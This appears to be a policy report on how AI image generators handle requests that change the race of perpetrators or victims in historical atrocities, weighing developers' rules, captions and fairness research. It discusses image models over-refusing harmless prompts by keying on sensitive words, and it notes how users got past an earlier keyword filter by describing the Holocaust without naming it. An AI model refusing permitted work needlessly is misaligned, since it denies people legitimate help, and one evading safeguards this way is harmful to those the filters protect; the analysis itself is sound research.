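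Image models already refuse some harmless requests. *OVERT* (2025) measures how often this happens, using 4,600 harmless prompts generated automatically to provoke unnecessary refusals and 1,785 unsafe ones for comparison. The paper attributes part of the problem to models relying heavily on sensitive keywords, regardless of context or intent. The benchmark covers nine broad categories of safety risk but doesn't specifically test historical pictures, so it doesn't show how often a model would refuse to draw the Indian Legion.

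A better check would compare the request with the historical record. Wan and colleagues made DALL-E 3 more accurate by giving it the facts about who took part in an event, and the same approach could supply the fact that the Indian Legion existed. It would work less well for obscure massacres, where the system may find little information.

### When a true picture misleads

People have used genuine photographs of Black men in Confederate uniform to make the slaveholding side in the American Civil War look less guilty. According to The New Republic's *The Making of a White Supremacist Myth*, the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a heritage group, wanted to show that the South had fought for its freedom and not for slavery. The group's leaders found photographs of enslaved men in Confederate dress and records of Black people who drew Confederate pensions, and presented them as evidence of Black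 Confederate soldiers.

According to Levin's *Searching for Black Confederates*, the belief that Black men served as Confederate soldiers largely dates from the 1970s. These men actually worked for the army as personal servants and forced labourers. They faced danger in camp and on the battlefield, but they were still legally slaves, and Confederate veterans remembered them as former slaves rather than as comrades.

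The myth was still being used in 2015, after a white gunman murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston and photographs emerged of him holding the Confederate flag. The Daily Beast's *The Myth of the Black Confederate Soldier* quotes the response of the heritage group's South Carolina division, which said that Black Confederates had fought "in the trenches beside their White brothers" under that flag. The statement sought to exonerate the Confederacy without changing the race of anyone in an image.

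Pictures of the Indian Legion could also be used as supposed proof that the Nazis weren't racist. But The Wire reports that Hitler considered Indians an inferior race, that the legion's German officers used racist slurs for them in private, and that the regime wanted the legion mainly for propaganda against Britain. A Wehrmacht propaganda team photographed Field Marshal Rommel with the legion's soldiers to reassure Germans that the coast was well defended. An accurate AI picture of that scene would repeat the propaganda unless a caption explained the original photograph's purpose.

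How common a group was also matters. The Indian Legion's 3,500 men made up about one in 2,900 of the roughly ten million men serving in Germany's armed forces in 1943. The system should draw Indian soldiers if someone asks for the Indian Legion near Bordeaux, but not if someone asks for typical German soldiers. Similarly, an image of one Black prisoner in a concentration camp is accurate, but a camp full of Black prisoners would wrongly suggest that the Nazis had a centralised programme to murder Black people.

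A good caption for a rare case would therefore say how rare it was and why it happened, such as "Germany recruited about 3,500 Indian prisoners of war, largely for propaganda. Most of those it approached refused."

### Declared role reversal

In *Blonde Roots*, a satirical novel by the British-Nigerian writer Bernardine Evaristo, "blak Aphrikans" enslave "whyte Europanes". The heroine, Doris, is the daughter of English cabbage farmers. Slavers kidnap her as a child and ship her overseas. Her owner, whose initials are KKK, narrates part of the book and defends the trade with mock racial science.

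Malorie Blackman's *Noughts & Crosses*, a series of novels for young adults that began in 2001, is set in an alternative modern Britain where the dark-skinned Crosses rule over the lighter-skinned Noughts. Slavery has ended, but segregation continues, much as it did in the American South under the Jim Crow laws. In one scene a Nought girl wears a dark brown sticking plaster on her pale skin, because nobody makes plasters in any other colour. The scene may lead some white readers to think about the colour of plasters for the first time.

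The scene works because readers know that plasters in the real world are usually pinkish. A reader who didn't would see only an ugly plaster. The rest of the series depends on the same kind of comparison, as does *Blonde Roots*, in which an African slaveholder's contempt for European customs is funny and horrible because readers know that European slaveholders had the same contempt for African customs.

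Reversing both roles also preserves the racial divide between slaveholders and enslaved people, which changing only one role erases. Evaristo's slaveholders still justify that divide with a theory of race. Because the divide defined Atlantic slavery, a reader can learn how the system worked.

Both writers also make the invention hard to miss. Evaristo's spellings remind readers of it throughout, and nobody can crop them out like a label on a picture. Blackman's names for her groups, Noughts and Crosses, have a similar effect. A twelve-year-old who has never heard of Jim Crow might finish the first novel without knowing who segregated whom in reality, but wouldn't have learned anything false about a real group, since neither group has ever existed.

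When the BBC broadcast its adaptation of *Noughts & Crosses* in 2020, some people accused the story of being anti-white, which Blackman dismissed as absurd. The accusation is hard to reconcile with the story's sympathetic portrayal of white people living under segregation. *Blonde Roots* won the Orange Prize's youth panel award in 2009, which suggests that younger readers could follow the satire, though a prize panel is not a typical audience.

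A more serious objection is that role reversal suggests Africans could just as easily have enslaved Europeans. Slavery may then look like bad luck, or like something any powerful group would do, and the people who actually did it may look less responsible. Evaristo's satire partly answers this, because her slaveholders make recognisably the same excuses as European ones did. But a reader could still conclude only that everyone is capable of cruelty, which is true but understates the actual slaveholders' responsibility.

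Asking an AI system for a story in this tradition, or for a picture of a scene from one of these novels, is low-risk. A story can establish its invented world in a few paragraphs, but a single image needs a visible sign that the world is invented, such as the flag of an imaginary country or a street name from the novel. Without one, only people who have read the request will recognize a realistic picture of Black men selling white captives as role reversal.

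### Stage casts and invented worlds

A school in Seoul that puts on a play about the Holocaust will cast Korean pupils as Jews and as Germans because those are the pupils it has. It isn't using casting to make a point, as *Hamilton* and the Latino production of *The Diary of Anne Frank* did, and nobody in the audience will conclude that the Nazis were Korean.

If the drama teacher asks an AI system for a poster showing the cast in costume, the picture is accurate because it shows Korean pupils performing a play. The poster should name the play and the school, as posters normally do. If the teacher wants the actors shown on a realistic wartime street instead of on stage, the picture starts to resemble a record of the war, and a caption becomes more important.

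Atrocities in invented worlds usually carry even less risk. A fantasy novelist may want a picture of an empire's dark-skinned soldiers burning a village of pale-skinned farmers. No real village burned, so the picture can't shift the blame for it or hide its victims. A system that refused because the soldiers were dark-skinned would make the same mistake as the filter for race words.

A story or picture set in an invented world can still accuse a real group. A race of hook-nosed moneylenders who secretly start every war is a familiar antisemitic story, even in a fictional setting. A picture can also borrow so many details from a real crime, such as striped uniforms, watchtowers and cattle trucks, that viewers recognize the crime at once and notice only that the victims have changed. Giving an imperial soldier dark skin isn't enough to make such an accusation, though a writer who makes every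 cruel people dark and every innocent one pale might want to think about that pattern.

### One request and six variations

The responses below are judgements. Someone who puts more weight on artistic freedom would agree to make more of the pictures, and someone who doubts that labels work would agree to fewer.

A user asks for a realistic photograph of people waiting to be sold at a New Orleans slave market in 1841, all of them white, and gives no caption or purpose. The risk is erasure, and the image would be useful to anyone spreading the "Irish slaves" myth. But it might also be for a novel, so a reasonable response is to ask what the picture is for. Each variation below changes one feature of this request.

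Suppose a user asks for a picture of a slave market in which the people for sale are Black, as they were in reality, but every buyer is Jewish. This request recasts the perpetrators. The picture would illustrate the old antisemitic claim that Jews dominated the slave trade, and it would leave out the other slaveholders. The system should decline and offer an accurate picture of the market. The user's stated purpose would make little difference, because the picture would be just as useful to an antisemite once it was shared.

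**Realism.** The user wants a flat, modern cartoon of the white captives instead of a photograph. The risk is still erasure, but few people would take the cartoon as evidence. The system could make it with a short caption saying that the people sold at these markets were Africans and their descendants. An imitation of a nineteenth-century engraving would be riskier because people could easily use it in "Irish slaves" memes.

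The user asks for the photograph with the words "What if it had been us?" in large letters across the middle. The caption makes clear that the scene is invented, and removing it would damage the picture. Some risk of erasure remains because the words don't identify the real victims, but the system can simply make the picture. If the user wanted the words "The white slaves that history forgot", the system should decline, because the picture would then present a false claim about the past.

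The user wants the man at the front to be a white Solomon Northup. Kidnappers sold Northup, a free Black man from New York, into slavery in 1841, and he later described his ordeal in *Twelve Years a Slave*. They could sell him because he was Black, so making him white would contradict what happened to him. The picture would erase a particular victim as well as the group he belonged to. The system should offer to show either Northup as he was or an invented white character with another name.

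The user explains that the picture is for a worksheet for nine-year-olds. This makes erasure more likely, because the worksheet may be the first thing some of the children learn about slavery, and they have good reason to trust it. The teacher probably wants white pupils to imagine themselves in the market. The system should offer an accurate picture with a writing exercise, which would do that without the false history. For a university lecture on how fake history spreads, it could make the picture as first requested, with a specific label.

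This request swaps both roles, so the captives are white and the buyers are Black. Most adults know enough about American slavery to notice the swap, though the picture would carry all three risks if anyone believed it. The user may well want the kind of reversal that Evaristo wrote. The system could make the picture with a label and suggest putting an imaginary city's name on the front of the building.

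That last answer depends heavily on which history the user wants to reverse. A realistic photograph of Chinese soldiers killing Japanese civilians at Nanjing in 1937 also swaps both roles, but many people outside East Asia wouldn't notice the swap. The system should decline this request because those viewers would see the massacre's victims as its perpetrators.

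## What AI developers' rules now say about altered history

OpenAI's published rules would probably prohibit a picture of a slave market where every buyer is Jewish, because it makes an accusation against a protected group. They would probably allow a picture of white people for sale in the same market, because it insults nobody. The outcome depends on how OpenAI's models and safety checks apply its rules on hatred, extremism and deepfakes, which OpenAI didn't write with either picture in mind.

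### OpenAI's looser image rules of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator and relaxed two rules that affect racial recasting. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, said ChatGPT would now draw hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral contexts, as long as the picture didn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. It would also change people's racial features on request. She thought that refusing to make someone's eyes look more Asian had wrongly implied there was something offensive about looking Asian.

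The old restrictions might have blocked a picture of a Black concentration camp guard for both the swastika and the change of race. They might also have blocked an accurate picture of the Indian soldiers who served in the German army. The new rules make the accurate picture easier to get, but they don't address requests that combine the swastika with a change of race to misrepresent history.

The new generator could also produce photorealistic pictures and transform pictures that users supplied, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). A user could therefore change the people in a real photograph of an atrocity.

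### The rule on hateful content

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It bans hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and language that "demeans or dehumanizes". Neither users nor outside developers can override this ban. The ban exempts hateful material in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as the model doesn't endorse it.

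A reviewer could reasonably decide that a picture of ten Jewish slave traders demeans Jews because it repeats an old accusation against them, even though it contains no slur and the rule is mostly about language. A picture of Black guards at Dachau is harder to judge, because reviewers might disagree about whether it demeans Black men by showing them as Nazis or is only wrong about history.

The rule offers little reason to refuse the picture of white captives in New Orleans, because the picture doesn't demean the white people in it or the Black people it leaves out. A caption telling Black Americans to get over slavery might break the rule, but a user can add that caption after downloading the picture.

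A related rule forbids praising or helping violent extremists, and OpenAI's examples show when a disclaimer is enough. The model may quote a 1930s leaflet that calls Jews parasites if it identifies the line as propaganda and explains the harm. But it may not write a recruitment pamphlet for Islamic State, even with a note rejecting the group's views. Unlike the quotation, the pamphlet would be new material, ready to use. A photorealistic picture of Jewish slave traders is closer to the pamphlet, so a label would probably not make it acceptable.

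OpenAI also restricts extreme gore but makes exceptions for historical, news and artistic contexts. A graphic picture of the Nanjing massacre could qualify as historical whether it shows Japanese soldiers killing Chinese civilians or the reverse, unless the system checks which version is accurate.

Users can't avoid these rules by supplying the original picture. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or otherwise transform sensitive material that a user provides, but not add forbidden content to it. If someone uploads a picture of a real slave auction and asks the model to make the buyers look Jewish, the edit would add an accusation against Jews that the original picture didn't contain.

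### When the user asks for something untrue

OpenAI gives truthfulness less protection than its ban on hate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults. Users can override them only with an explicit instruction, which keeps the change in factual stance "transparent and legible".

This works for a novelist who asks for white captives, but it doesn't help people who later see the picture without knowing what was requested. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's intent or what will happen to its output.

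OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The notes mention no change to the rule on hate, although they refer to a few small changes without describing them.

The guidance on false premises could help with some requests, but not with others that could produce the same picture. If a user asks for a picture of "the Irish slaves who built Jamaica", the model should presumably correct the claim. If the user asks it to draw Jamaica's enslaved Africans as Irish, there is no false premise to correct, because the user has openly asked for a change.

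A model can also ask what the picture is for, since OpenAI wants its models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. But OpenAI doesn't want them to make users defend their morals. In one of its examples, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model breaks the guidance if it emphasises the need to justify the business ethically. Briefly asking whether a slave-market picture is for a novel or a history lesson seems to fit this guidance.

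### How ChatGPT checks a picture

The *Model Spec* covers the behaviour of the model, while ChatGPT has separate safety checks for images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document from 8 September, describes the order in which they happen:

1. **The request.** A language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator. If the request breaks OpenAI's policies, ChatGPT refuses it.
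2. **The inputs.** A second model checks all the text and pictures that go into the generator. OpenAI also analyses the prompt and any uploaded picture together, to detect malicious edits.
3. **The finished image.** The second model checks the result before the user sees it, and blocks it if it breaks a policy.

Analysing the prompt and picture together should be particularly useful for detecting recasting. A photograph of Black people picking cotton under an overseer is harmless on its own, as is the prompt "make these people white" for many photographs, but combining them erases who did the work. The check can only block this edit if a policy forbids it.

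OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives some idea of how well the checks work. OpenAI tried 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. In the standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of the pictures broke the rules. The check on the finished image would have caught 598 of these, and the check on the request would have caught 529. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27.

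The user's request may be better evidence of recasting than the finished image, because a picture of the Nanjing Massacre with perpetrators and victims swapped could look much like an accurate one.

The request check also has to detect descriptions, not just individual words. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, describes an earlier OpenAI filter that responded to the word "Holocaust". Users could get past it by describing the atrocities without using the word. OpenAI now uses language models for this check, which should make it harder to bypass this way.

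Images 2.0 also has a slower "thinking" mode, in which 6.7% of the test pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22% in standard mode. OpenAI explains it trained this mode to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. Doing this with recasting requests could repeat part of the Gemini problem. A user who asked for white captives might receive Black ones, which would be accurate but not what they requested. ChatGPT should at least explain the change.

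In both cards, OpenAI warns that more realistic generators could produce convincing deepfakes of real "people, places or events", and says that such images break its usage policies. This is the closest either card comes to a rule on false history. A photorealistic AI picture of a slave market might count as a deepfake of a real event whether or not the people for sale are the right race, because their race doesn't affect how convincingly the picture imitates a photograph.

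OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on nine categories of forbidden content, including hate, extremism, violence and politics, but none covers false history. For hate, 0.36% of the test prompts produced a forbidden picture that the checks missed, the same as for Images 2.0. For extremism, the share fell from 2.56% to zero, which could be a difference of one picture in a test of 39 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant change in the share of forbidden pictures that got through. A picture that changed the race of perpetrators or victims would count as safe in these tests if it broke none of the written policies.

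Neither system card treats changing the perpetrators differently from changing the victims, and nor do the *Model Spec*'s rules on hate, extremism and gore.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans content that promotes hatred. Its section on misinformation covers topics such as fraud, impersonation and misleading claims about elections and health, but has no rule about historical atrocities. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. The policy would therefore apply to a recasting request much as OpenAI's rules do, giving strong grounds for objecting to the Jewish slave traders but few for objecting to the white captives.

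Meta went further on the Holocaust in October 2020, when the company, then called Facebook, banned posts that deny or distort it. That rule can apply to a picture that insults nobody, but Meta wrote it for posts on its platforms and limited it to the Holocaust. In January 2026, German memorials asked social media companies to act against distorted AI pictures, so they evidently didn't think existing rules were enough.

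Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best for the group as a whole. If asked for a photograph of white captives, Claude would have to weigh the needs of novelists and teachers against the risk that others would use the image to spread the "Irish slaves" myth. This approach could lead to different answers for recasting perpetrators and recasting victims, but the constitution has no separate rule for either.

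### What each kind of rule would miss

Rules against hatred cover harm to a group, usually the one pictured, while rules against distortion cover misrepresentation of the crime. Makhortykh bases his account of Holocaust distortion on the IHRA's definition.

The table applies the two kinds of rule to five requests. No developer has published a ruling on any of these requests, so the answers are judgements.

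| Request | Rule against hatred | Rule against Holocaust distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A slave market where every buyer is Jewish | Probably catches it | Misses it, because it isn't about the Holocaust |
| Black guards at Dachau | Might catch it | Probably catches it, as false blame |
| A racially mixed SS unit | Probably misses it | Might catch it, as exoneration |
| White captives at a New Orleans slave market | Probably misses it | Misses it, because it isn't about the Holocaust |
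| Russians in place of the Jews shot at Babyn Yar | Probably misses it | Might catch it, if the rule covers the victims' identity |

Rules against hatred are better at catching images that change the perpetrators' race than images that change the victims' race, because the former can accuse the group they show. The rules are weak at catching images that clear the real perpetrators' group of blame, and weaker still at catching images that erase the real victims. The victims' group is usually absent from those images, so a system that searches for insults will find nothing.

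A rule against Holocaust distortion covers more images that exonerate the perpetrators, but it also has a gap. Makhortykh's examples concern how many people died and who was responsible. A picture of Babyn Yar could get both right and still hide that the Germans shot the victims because they were Jews. A developer would have to add the victims' identity to the rule to be sure it covers such a picture.

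Extending the rule to every atrocity would cover slavery and Nanjing, but the developer would also have to decide many more historical questions, such as how the Indian Legion behaved in France, which is disputed. Makhortykh thinks international human rights standards point towards a narrower approach, in which developers prevent antisemitic and denialist claims but don't regulate other aspects of how AI presents the Holocaust. He also notes that avoiding denial and distortion may not be enough, because developers still have to choose which accurate information to show.

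He recommends that developers assess the human rights risks of their systems, disclose how they moderate content, embed signed data in AI-generated media, and consult survivors, Jewish communities and other experts. He also advises governments to regulate disinformation while protecting free expression, schools to teach AI literacy and Holocaust history, archives to digitise more of their collections, and researchers to study how AI systems handle this history.

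### Can a system recognise false history?

A rule against distortion is only useful if the system can recognise distortion. Makhortykh describes small experiments from 2023 in which chatbots could identify false claims about the Holocaust if given definitions of the different kinds of falsehood. They were less reliable when a claim was only partly false, such as that all Nazi camps had gas chambers. An image that changes the race of perpetrators or victims is often partly false in the same way, because the place and uniforms are still accurate. Current models may do better, but they would need testing on this kind of error.

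Wan and colleagues tested a related ability in image generators with DoFaiR, a 2024 benchmark. They used a language model to compile the entries. Two people checked a sample of 130 entries and judged about 93% correct.

The accuracy score for the largest racial group in a picture is easy to misread. It is the share of the software's seven racial groups that the picture correctly shows as the largest group or not the largest. Suppose the real participants were mostly East Asian and the picture shows mostly white people. The picture is wrong about East Asian and white people but right that none of the other five groups was the largest, so it scores

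5/7 ≈ 71%.

A picture dominated by the wrong race can therefore score 71%, so the five-point drop that diversity instructions caused in DALL-E 3's average score was more serious than it looks.

A second score measures whether the picture includes the right races, regardless of how many people of each race it shows. The table shows DALL-E 3's results and gives a range where the researchers tried two diversity instructions.

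| What DALL-E 3 received | Accuracy for the races included |
|---|---|
| A plain prompt | 65% |
| A diversity instruction | 56–57% |
| The instruction, after a language model had reasoned step by step | 63–65% |
| The instruction, with facts recalled by a language model | 61–66% |
| The instruction, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69% |

Retrieving the facts worked better than relying on the language model's memory or prompting it to reason more. Wan and colleagues noticed that step-by-step reasoning could go wrong even when the model had the history right. It might correctly state that only men had taken part in an event, then plan how to include women because the instruction had asked for diversity.

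DoFaiR tests whether pictures stay accurate when the instructions ask for diversity in general, not when a user asks to change the race of a particular group. If a user asks for Black guards at Dachau, the system can't both follow the request and produce an accurate picture. A test of such requests would need to record whether the system declined, asked about the purpose, added a label or offered an accurate picture instead. It would also need separate scores for perpetrators and victims, which DoFaiR doesn't provide.

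The newer Images 2.0 can search the web in its thinking mode, so ChatGPT can look up who took part in an event before drawing it. OpenAI doesn't report in either of its 2026 system cards whether this makes pictures of historical events more accurate.

### Labels and Article 50 of the EU AI Act

OpenAI labels the pictures that ChatGPT makes with hidden C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. With Images 2.5, it also uses SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to make the labelling more resilient.

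Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes some labelling a legal duty. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as artificial. People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless they are acting for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic.

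The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Lawmakers have since amended parts of its timetable and given providers of generators already on the market extra time to add the machine-readable mark.

When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker must still disclose that the work contains AI-generated or altered content, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. A film-maker who changed the race of a massacre's victims could probably put the notice in the credits. A person who posts a picture altered in this way on a private account may not have to disclose anything, although the generator's hidden mark should still be in the file.

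Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to say what is false in an AI-generated image. The label "This image was generated by AI" would satisfy it for both an accurate picture of the Nanjing massacre and one that made the soldiers Chinese and the victims Japanese.

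## Whether the two kinds of request need different rules

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have no published rule that treats changing the perpetrators' race differently from changing the victims' race. A developer writing a rule on recasting could choose from at least four approaches: one rule for both roles, a separate rule for each, a rule about deception, or letting users decide within the law.

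Hardly anyone has argued about recasting in these terms. German memorials have asked for something close to the deception rule, and an OpenAI manager has defended something close to user choice. The arguments below for a single rule and for separate rules were constructed for this report, though people at Facebook once had a similar dispute about hate speech.

### One rule for both roles

A developer could decline every request for a realistic picture that changes the race of people in a real atrocity, and offer an accurate picture instead. Users could then predict the outcome, and moderators wouldn't have to decide whether inventing Black camp guards is worse than leaving enslaved Africans out of a slave market. People who suspect AI companies of favouring some groups would also have less to complain about. Their suspicion has some basis. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a 2024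 study in which chatbots often agreed to argue one side of a controversial topic but not the other, although the researchers called this evidence anecdotal.

The US government has adopted an accuracy standard that doesn't distinguish between perpetrators and victims. A July 2025 executive order set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) justifies the order partly by complaining that one major model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's guidance on applying the order, says models must "prioritize historical accuracy" when users want factual information or analysis.

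This would do little about recasting that users request. A user who asks for white captives at a slave market isn't asking for facts, and the rule against building partisan or ideological judgements into a model exempts judgements the user prompted. The memo covers only federal purchases, and agencies have to apply it to image tools only "where practicable".

### Separate rules for perpetrators and victims

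The argument for separate rules is that the two kinds of request harm different people in different ways. A realistic picture of Jewish slave traders spreads an accusation that Jews alive today have to answer. A picture of white captives involves no such accusation, but it leaves Black Americans out of their own history. A caption naming the real victims can correct that omission, whereas an accusation is hard to withdraw once people have seen it. A developer could therefore decline to recast perpetrators in realistic pictures, but agree to recast victims if the picture carries such a caption.

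*Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) gives this approach some support, although it is about race, sex and disability and doesn't discuss roles in an atrocity. In one of its examples, a set of test sentences for language models applies every stereotype to every group. "Women should not be in the STEM fields" becomes the same sentence about Asians, which isn't a stereotype and may be the reverse of one. Wang argues that anyone who carries a method over from one kind of discrimination to another should have to justify doing so.

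By the same reasoning, a developer who wrote a rule with Black camp guards in mind shouldn't assume that it suits white captives. But Wang adds that many methods, such as measuring pay gaps, work well for every group. A developer may still use one rule for both roles if there are good reasons to.

### A rule about deception

In an open letter that the Arolsen Archives published, German memorials call for a label on all AI-generated content, whatever the motive behind it. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, backed the demand and said platforms should remove such images when necessary, according to CBS News. The memorials don't object to AI itself and think it can be useful for teaching history.

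A developer who shared the memorials' concern would consider how easily people could mistake a picture for a historical record and what false belief it would give them. Whether the request changes the race of perpetrators or victims could be one cue among several, so a request to change the perpetrators' race would raise suspicion but would not be enough to decide the case. The memorials did not propose using this cue; it is this report's suggestion.

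The great advantage of this approach is that it is based on harm. It does not restrict a school's poster for its Holocaust play or Evaristo's reversed world. It also covers misleading pictures in which nobody's race has changed, such as those showing well-fed prisoners in a concentration camp.

### The user's choice within the law

The best argument for user choice is that refusing requests can prevent worthwhile work. Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, which accompanied OpenAI's looser image rules of March 2025, argues that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Jang thinks companies dwell on the worst possible use of a picture and rarely count the ideas lost when a system refuses. They also fail to foresee many of the uses people find. For example, a novelist who asks for a picture of white captives may have a better reason than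 anyone at OpenAI would think of.

Jang doesn't support allowing everything lawful. OpenAI still tries to refuse harmful uses of hate symbols, and is stricter where minors are involved. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, also accept that AI companies need safeguards, but want them to be clearly defined and proportionate. The pure version of user choice is therefore also a constructed position, which neither source holds.

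It also needs a law to refer to. The think tank's earlier report, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), judged companies' policies against two articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 protects people's right to seek and share ideas, and Article 20(2) bans certain kinds of incitement to hatred. Neither applies directly to private companies. A picture of Jewish slave traders with no caption would probably not count as incitement, so the user could have it. The answer might also depend on where the user lives, since Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States.

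OpenAI created a list that lets public figures opt out of pictures of them. The people murdered at Babyn Yar can't opt out, and nobody could do so on behalf of all Jews or all Black Americans.

### Is a rule that depends on direction discriminatory?

A rule that treats changes to perpetrators differently from changes to victims is neutral about race, at least on paper. It would decline requests for both Black guards at Dachau and white European soldiers at Nanjing. The equal-treatment objection becomes serious when a developer's answer also depends on which race the user asks for, for example if it refuses to make perpetrators Black but agrees to make them white. Two users making the same kind of request would then get different answers because of the race they named.

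Facebook's staff disagreed about a similar question. In 2021 Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reported in The Washington Post that the company had applied the same hate speech rules to attacks on every race. According to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the "hate speech" subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior. But when company researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples, minorities were the target of almost all of the ten that users rated worst.

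The researchers proposed that the software automatically delete only hate speech against people who are Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of more than one race. Moderators would still have reviewed other posts that users reported. Executives rejected most of the plan, partly because automatic deletion would no longer have covered attacks on Mexicans or women. But they agreed to stop automatically removing comments about white people, men and Americans. Fox Business covered this narrower change under the headline *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech* and reported that comments about "whites" and "men" would now count as "low sensitivity".

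The executives' complaint about Mexicans and women was fair. Any list of protected groups leaves somebody out, and so would a list of races that an image generator won't draw as perpetrators. But a rule that doesn't rank groups can also produce strange results. Fortune (2017) described earlier Facebook guidelines that treated slurs against "white men" as hate speech because race and sex were both protected categories. Slurs against "black children" didn't count because age wasn't protected.

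### When fairness requires a distinction

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that developers have confused two meanings of "discriminate": telling groups apart and treating them unjustly. Their first example is Gemini's racially diverse Nazis, and another is its suggestion that the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch play the last emperor of China. Of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 were based on treating groups identically.

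They distinguish questions of fact from questions of value. Whether American law lets a synagogue hire only a Jewish director is a question of fact. Whether a guest at a costume party should avoid wearing a war bonnet is a question of value, which they answer differently depending on whether the guest is Lakota or white. A test of values should state the value behind it, so that people can dispute it.

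Historical research can show whether the SS admitted Black men, but it won't settle whether it is worse to accuse Jews falsely than to leave out enslaved Africans, because that is a question of value.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight tests with 2,000 questions each. In every test, half the questions call for a distinction between two groups and half call for none. They used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

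contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

A model that always made a distinction, and got it right wherever one was called for, would score 1,000/1,000 = 1 for difference awareness but only 1,000/(1,000 + 1,000) = 0.5 for contextual awareness, because half of its distinctions would be uncalled for. A developer who treated every change of perpetrators as worse than every change of victims would likewise be applying a real difference to cases where it doesn't belong.

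The researchers tested ten language models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests had nearly perfect scores on those but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after that instruction, that neither sex was.

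By contrast, prompts that encouraged distinctions could improve difference awareness but worsened contextual awareness. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can teach a model when a distinction is appropriate. Their scores may not apply to current image generators because the questions were multiple choice, half the tests were explicitly about the United States, and developers have since replaced the models.

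This approach answers part of the equal-treatment objection. In one of the tests, a false assumption counts as more harmful when it matches a stereotype, so taking a Muslim for a terrorist is worse than taking an atheist for one. On that reasoning, a picture of a New Orleans slave market where every buyer is Jewish is worse than one where every buyer is Norwegian. Both pictures are false, but only the first matches a popular accusation. A developer can ask of every group whether such an accusation exists, without ranking Jews above Norwegians. If a movement began to claim that Norwegians had run the slave trade, the answer for Norwegians should change.

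The company still has to decide which accusations are common enough to count, and users who distrust it will distrust those decisions. Publishing its reasons would help a little. A rule that refuses to depict Black perpetrators but allows white ones, whatever the accusation, can't be justified by how common an accusation is, and it seems fair to call it discriminatory.

A developer can avoid this argument by using a single rule or by letting users choose. Separate rules also avoid it if they depend only on whether the people being changed are perpetrators or victims. The deception rule can't avoid it, because a developer has to know which false beliefs are already circulating to judge whether a picture might mislead people.

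### Would a caption repair both harms?

Each picture could have a specific caption, since the classroom experiments with films suggest that corrections work better when they identify the error. The caption under the white captives might read, "The people sold at this market were Africans and their descendants, whom the law allowed others to own because of their race." Someone who reads this learns who the victims were and why they could be sold, and may know more about slavery afterwards than if they had seen nothing.

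The caption under the picture of Jewish buyers might read, "Jews were a tiny minority of American slaveholders." Readers then have to weigh one sentence against a vivid scene, and those who already believe the accusation may see the caption as part of a cover-up. If the picture makes people dislike Jews without changing their beliefs about the slave trade, as crime news did with Black suspects, a historical correction may not help at all.

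A caption therefore probably corrects erasure better than blame shifting, though nobody seems to have compared the two. This is the best argument for separate rules. The general label that the memorials want would not work as well as a caption, because "AI-generated" doesn't tell anyone that the victims at Babyn Yar were Jews.

Changing the perpetrators' race doesn't always implicate another group. A picture of a racially mixed SS unit makes the SS look less guilty without blaming any particular group, and a caption explaining that the SS selected its members by ancestry might repair most of the damage. Whether a caption works seems to depend on whether the picture implicates a real group, and knowing whether the perpetrators or the victims were changed is only a rough guide to that. A developer with a rule against deception could refuse pictures that implicate a real group and caption the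 others, whichever role had changed.

If the choice is left to users, a caption could be a default that they can remove. That suits a novelist designing a book cover, but it doesn't protect anyone who sees the picture later.

### When changing one role harms the other

*Hamilton* changed the race of slaveholders, and the people they enslaved disappeared from view. Changing the race of the victims can instead make the perpetrators look better. A picture that shows white people for sale in New Orleans too erases Black victims. It also partly exonerates the slaveholders, who look less racist if slavery seems to be a cruel business that took anyone it could get.

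A reviewer who checked perpetrator requests only for blame and victim requests only for erasure would miss both effects.

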